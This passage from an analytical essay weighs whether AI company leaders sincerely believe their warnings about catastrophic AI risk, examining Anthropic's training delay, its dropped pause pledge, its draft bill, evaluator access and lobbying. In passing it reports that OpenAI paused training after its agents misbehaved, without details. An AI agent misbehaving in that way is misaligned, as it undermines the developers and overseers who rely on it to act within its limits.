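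In November, Amodei announced voluntary steps that are closer to the subject of his warnings. Anthropic delayed the start of *pretraining* for its next model from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge amount of data. Anthropic also transferred dozens of technical staff to safety and related work, mostly from teams that improve or run its models, and it plans to transfer more than 100 others. For 14 days after it trains a model that advances the frontier, it won't use that model to improve later ones.

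Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic can confirm that pretraining was ever due to start in November. An X user quoted by Freedom Bunker suspects that the company missed its schedule and called the result moral restraint. But Anthropic had already told investors in its October S-1 that it had chosen to delay a training run for more than a month. A false statement there could have brought lawsuits, so the delay is probably real, and Amodei didn't invent it for the essay.

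The reason for the delay matters more. In the S-1, Anthropic said the delay was meant to protect the model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, from theft. Those weights are among the company's most valuable property, and accepting a real loss to protect them doesn't show much concern for the public. In November Amodei gave a second reason, to improve the model's alignment. Moving so many engineers to alignment work is harder to explain as a way to protect property.

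If the leading companies are three months apart, a six-week delay uses up about half of that lead. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) notes that smaller-scale research continued, which Amodei expects to recover some but not all of the lost time. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* mentions a more cynical reading of the calls for pacing, that the companies want relief from the enormous sums they are spending on the race. A slowdown by everyone might provide that relief, but a company that slows down alone saves some money now and risks losing its customers.

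Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after the September essay, and Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 ten days before its shares went on sale. Tech Trenches finds it suspicious that every warning this year has come close to a launch or a financing event, but admits that it can't prove anyone planned this. Such events were too frequent for the timing to prove intent. Anthropic launched products or took steps towards its share sale on 22 September, 26 October, 9 November and 19 November. Of the 80 days from Amodei's first essay to his second, 69 fell within eleven days of at least one of those dates.

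OpenAI paused the training of its most advanced models in September after its agents had misbehaved. A company would have reason to do that whatever its executives believed about the risk to humanity. Google has given up the least. Hassabis approved of the direction of Amodei's essay, and his company then released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. His agreement required him to give up almost nothing, though that doesn't show he was insincere.

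Anthropic risked losing a very large customer, the Pentagon, in a dispute over how the military could use Claude. This is evidence that the company will sometimes put a principle ahead of a sale. But the dispute wasn't about extinction, so it provides little evidence of whether the company's executives are candid when they warn about that risk.

### What the companies asked for

In February 2026, however, Anthropic rewrote its safety policy and dropped a pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it didn't have a significant lead over a competitor. A company that warned only for gain would want to drop such a pledge just before keeping it became expensive, but one that believed its warnings might also drop it if it expected a less careful rival to overtake it during the pause. The November delay shows that Anthropic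 is still willing to stop for a while, but it alone now decides when and for how long.

The one step Anthropic committed to alone in September was admitting outside evaluators, which, as Infobae remarks, lets other people check on the company but doesn't slow it down. Conrad Stosz, who used to lead the government's AI testing centre, complained to the Associated Press that the companies wanted to set their own criteria and pick their own evaluators rather than ask for more oversight from that centre. He now works for one of the private evaluation labs, so he has a professional interest in the outcome. Amodei partly met the objection in November, when he proposed compulsory testing by a government agency or government-licensed third parties.

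The evaluators have not had quite the access that Amodei promised. Mowshowitz says in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the labs are doing good things but not giving outsiders the full access an employee has, largely to protect trade secrets. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, spent August to October inside Anthropic. It found that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as before and attributed roughly 80 percent of the acceleration to Anthropic's own use of AI. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative, so readers have to take more of the finding on trust than they expected. Amodei had promised not to suppress findings merely because they were unfavourable, and this one was not unfavourable, since investors like to hear that a company is speeding up.

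The most awkward document is a draft bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress. Politico reported on it in October, and the full 37 pages became public a few days later. According to Tech Trenches, the bill would have let only the Commerce Department ask a court to halt a model, and only if there was an imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage or killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The bill would also have overridden state rules on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting.

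Many people attacked the 50-casualty threshold, but The New Republic's *The States Leading the Way on Regulating AI* shows that California's SB 53 uses nearly the same numbers. The draft's preemption of state laws is a better reason for suspicion. CNA's *Anthropic CEO says proposed 10-year ban on state AI regulation 'too blunt'* reports that in June 2025 Amodei had opposed a ten-year ban on state AI laws as "too blunt" because there was no federal plan to replace them. The draft offered federal rules in exchange, so it didn't flatly contradict him. But an Anthropic policy lead soon promised to change the language, and by the end of November Amodei was writing that federal rules should mainly set a minimum and that states should be free to go further in most areas.

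Anthropic asked congressional staff for less than its chief executive asked for in public. It may have been proposing what it thought a Republican Congress could pass. It may also have preferred one set of mild rules to fifty different sets of state rules, as most large companies would. Either explanation could be true even if everyone at Anthropic believed the danger was real. Still, somebody who thought a model might kill everyone would presumably want officials to be able to stop it before the risk was imminent.

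OpenAI's lobbying has drawn similar complaints. Curi reported that Alex Bores, a Democratic state assemblymember in New York, commented on a post by OpenAI's head of global affairs that the company's proposals were vague and that it ultimately wanted to block states from regulating. But in June OpenAI was urging Congress to build on state laws, including a fairly strong one in Illinois that Anthropic also supports, according to Semafor's *ai lobbying intensifies around unlikely deal*. Chalfant (2026), in *Debatable*, reported that Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI had all started spending on politics to influence AI rules. The spending alone reveals little about motives, because executives would have to pay for campaigns whether they sincerely wanted strict laws or cynically wanted weak ones.

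Kokotajlo objects to all of this activity together. He told the Associated Press that the companies' talk was a way to "dissipate and redirect" the political will that had built up. That will showed no sign of dissipating that autumn, when, according to Mowshowitz, members of Congress were hurrying to meetings on extinction. Redirection is more plausible, and a company that answered public alarm with a bill as limited as Anthropic's draft would be doing something like it. Kokotajlo is convinced the danger is real, so he can think the executives are steering the response to suit themselves without thinking they made the danger up.

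The table shows separately what each item suggests about belief and about motive. Evidence of belief is "strong" if a person who didn't believe in the danger would have been much less likely to do or say the same thing.

| Item | Evidence that the leaders believe in the danger | Evidence of why they warn about it |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei's statements in 2013 and 2017 | Strong for that period, moderate for today | Rules out Anthropic's shares as the original motive |
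| Altman's post and email in 2015 | Moderate for that period, weak for today | Concern and ambition appear together |
| Survey of researchers | Weak, since it shows only that the belief is common | None |
| Resignations | Strong for those who left, weak for those who stayed | None for those who stayed |
| Holding back Mythos | Moderate for hacking, weak for extinction | Some evidence against pure commercial gain |
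| Six-week delay and staff transfers | Moderate | Weak, since better security also protects the company |
| Hostility in Washington | Weak | Counts against a wish to please politicians, not investors |
| Slow disclosure of accidents | None | Counts against fear as advertising |
| Dropping the pledge to pause | Weak evidence against | Weak evidence of commercial pressure |
| Anthropic's draft bill | Weak evidence against | Moderate evidence of a wish to shape the rules |

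Self-interest is easier to see in the remedies that executives propose than in the danger they describe. Amodei, Altman, Musk and Hassabis compete fiercely and have different things to sell, yet they all say that AI could be catastrophic. They and their rivals divide over what to do about it. Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026) describes the executives' competing blueprints as a clash over whether safety comes from spreading powerful AI or containing it. Amodei, who sells access to closed models, wants to contain it. Zuckerberg has argued for spreading it, and Meta could afford to give models away. Somebody who knew only how each company made its money could have guessed which side its chief executive would take. (It is possible that they chose their businesses to suit their opinions.)

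### People who play the danger down

Alexander mentions in brackets that LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, isn't worried and runs a $3 billion AI company, leaving readers to connect the two. But LeCun played down the danger for years before he founded that company, while he worked for Meta. If Amodei's early statements are good evidence that he means what he says, LeCun's are too. Nearly half of the researchers in the survey put the chance of extinction or disempowerment below 10 percent, so people can evidently be calm about the risk without owning shares in an AI company.

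Huang, who sells the chips, has a more obvious interest than LeCun. In a phone call with Trump that he took on stage at a conference, he agreed that there had been too much alarm and said that companies could choose to pace themselves. He lost nothing by saying this, and it pleased a powerful man. His one statement that would hurt his sales if anyone acted on it is that labs unable to contain their experiments should shut down. This is only weak evidence of his sincerity, because he can be fairly confident that nobody will shut them down.

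Sacks is a venture capitalist who co-chairs Trump's council of advisers on science and technology. He blames a "Doomer Industrial Complex" for the calls to slow down AI. He has financial and political reasons to dismiss those calls, because new rules could burden the kind of company that venture capitalists invest in, and he advises a president who wants America to win the AI race. According to Freedom Bunker, he also argues that Amodei shouldn't be in charge of Anthropic if Amodei really thinks the technology could wipe people out. People can judge that argument without knowing Sacks's motives.

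In his November essay, Amodei replies that the size of the risk depends on who builds AI systems and how, so it is wrong to treat the chance of disaster as fixed. If a careful company makes the whole industry safer, a person who fears disaster has a reason to run one. He adds that he would stop if he came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. Mowshowitz complains that Amodei doesn't explain why he thinks Anthropic can build it safely, or how he would find out that it couldn't. Those are serious gaps in Amodei's case for building AI, but they don't show that he is pretending to be afraid. Coxon thought Anthropic was being reckless because he believed in the danger.

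Smaller companies have interests too. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video start-up called Argil, described Amodei's plan as "Skynet with a press office", referring to the murderous computer network in the *Terminator* films. He objects that Amodei, who says a great deal about aligning AI, says nothing about aligning the officials who could switch it off. Le Pogam has a reason to dislike the plan, since start-ups gain from cheap, plentiful models, but that doesn't weaken his question about who would supervise the regulators.

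Critics have examined the people who warn about AI risks far more closely than the people who dismiss those warnings. Reporters and litigants have gone through what Amodei said in 2013 and what Altman wrote to Musk in 2015. A fair comparison would need the same kind of material from those who dismiss the warnings, including what Huang tells his board about the risks and what Sacks tells his investors.
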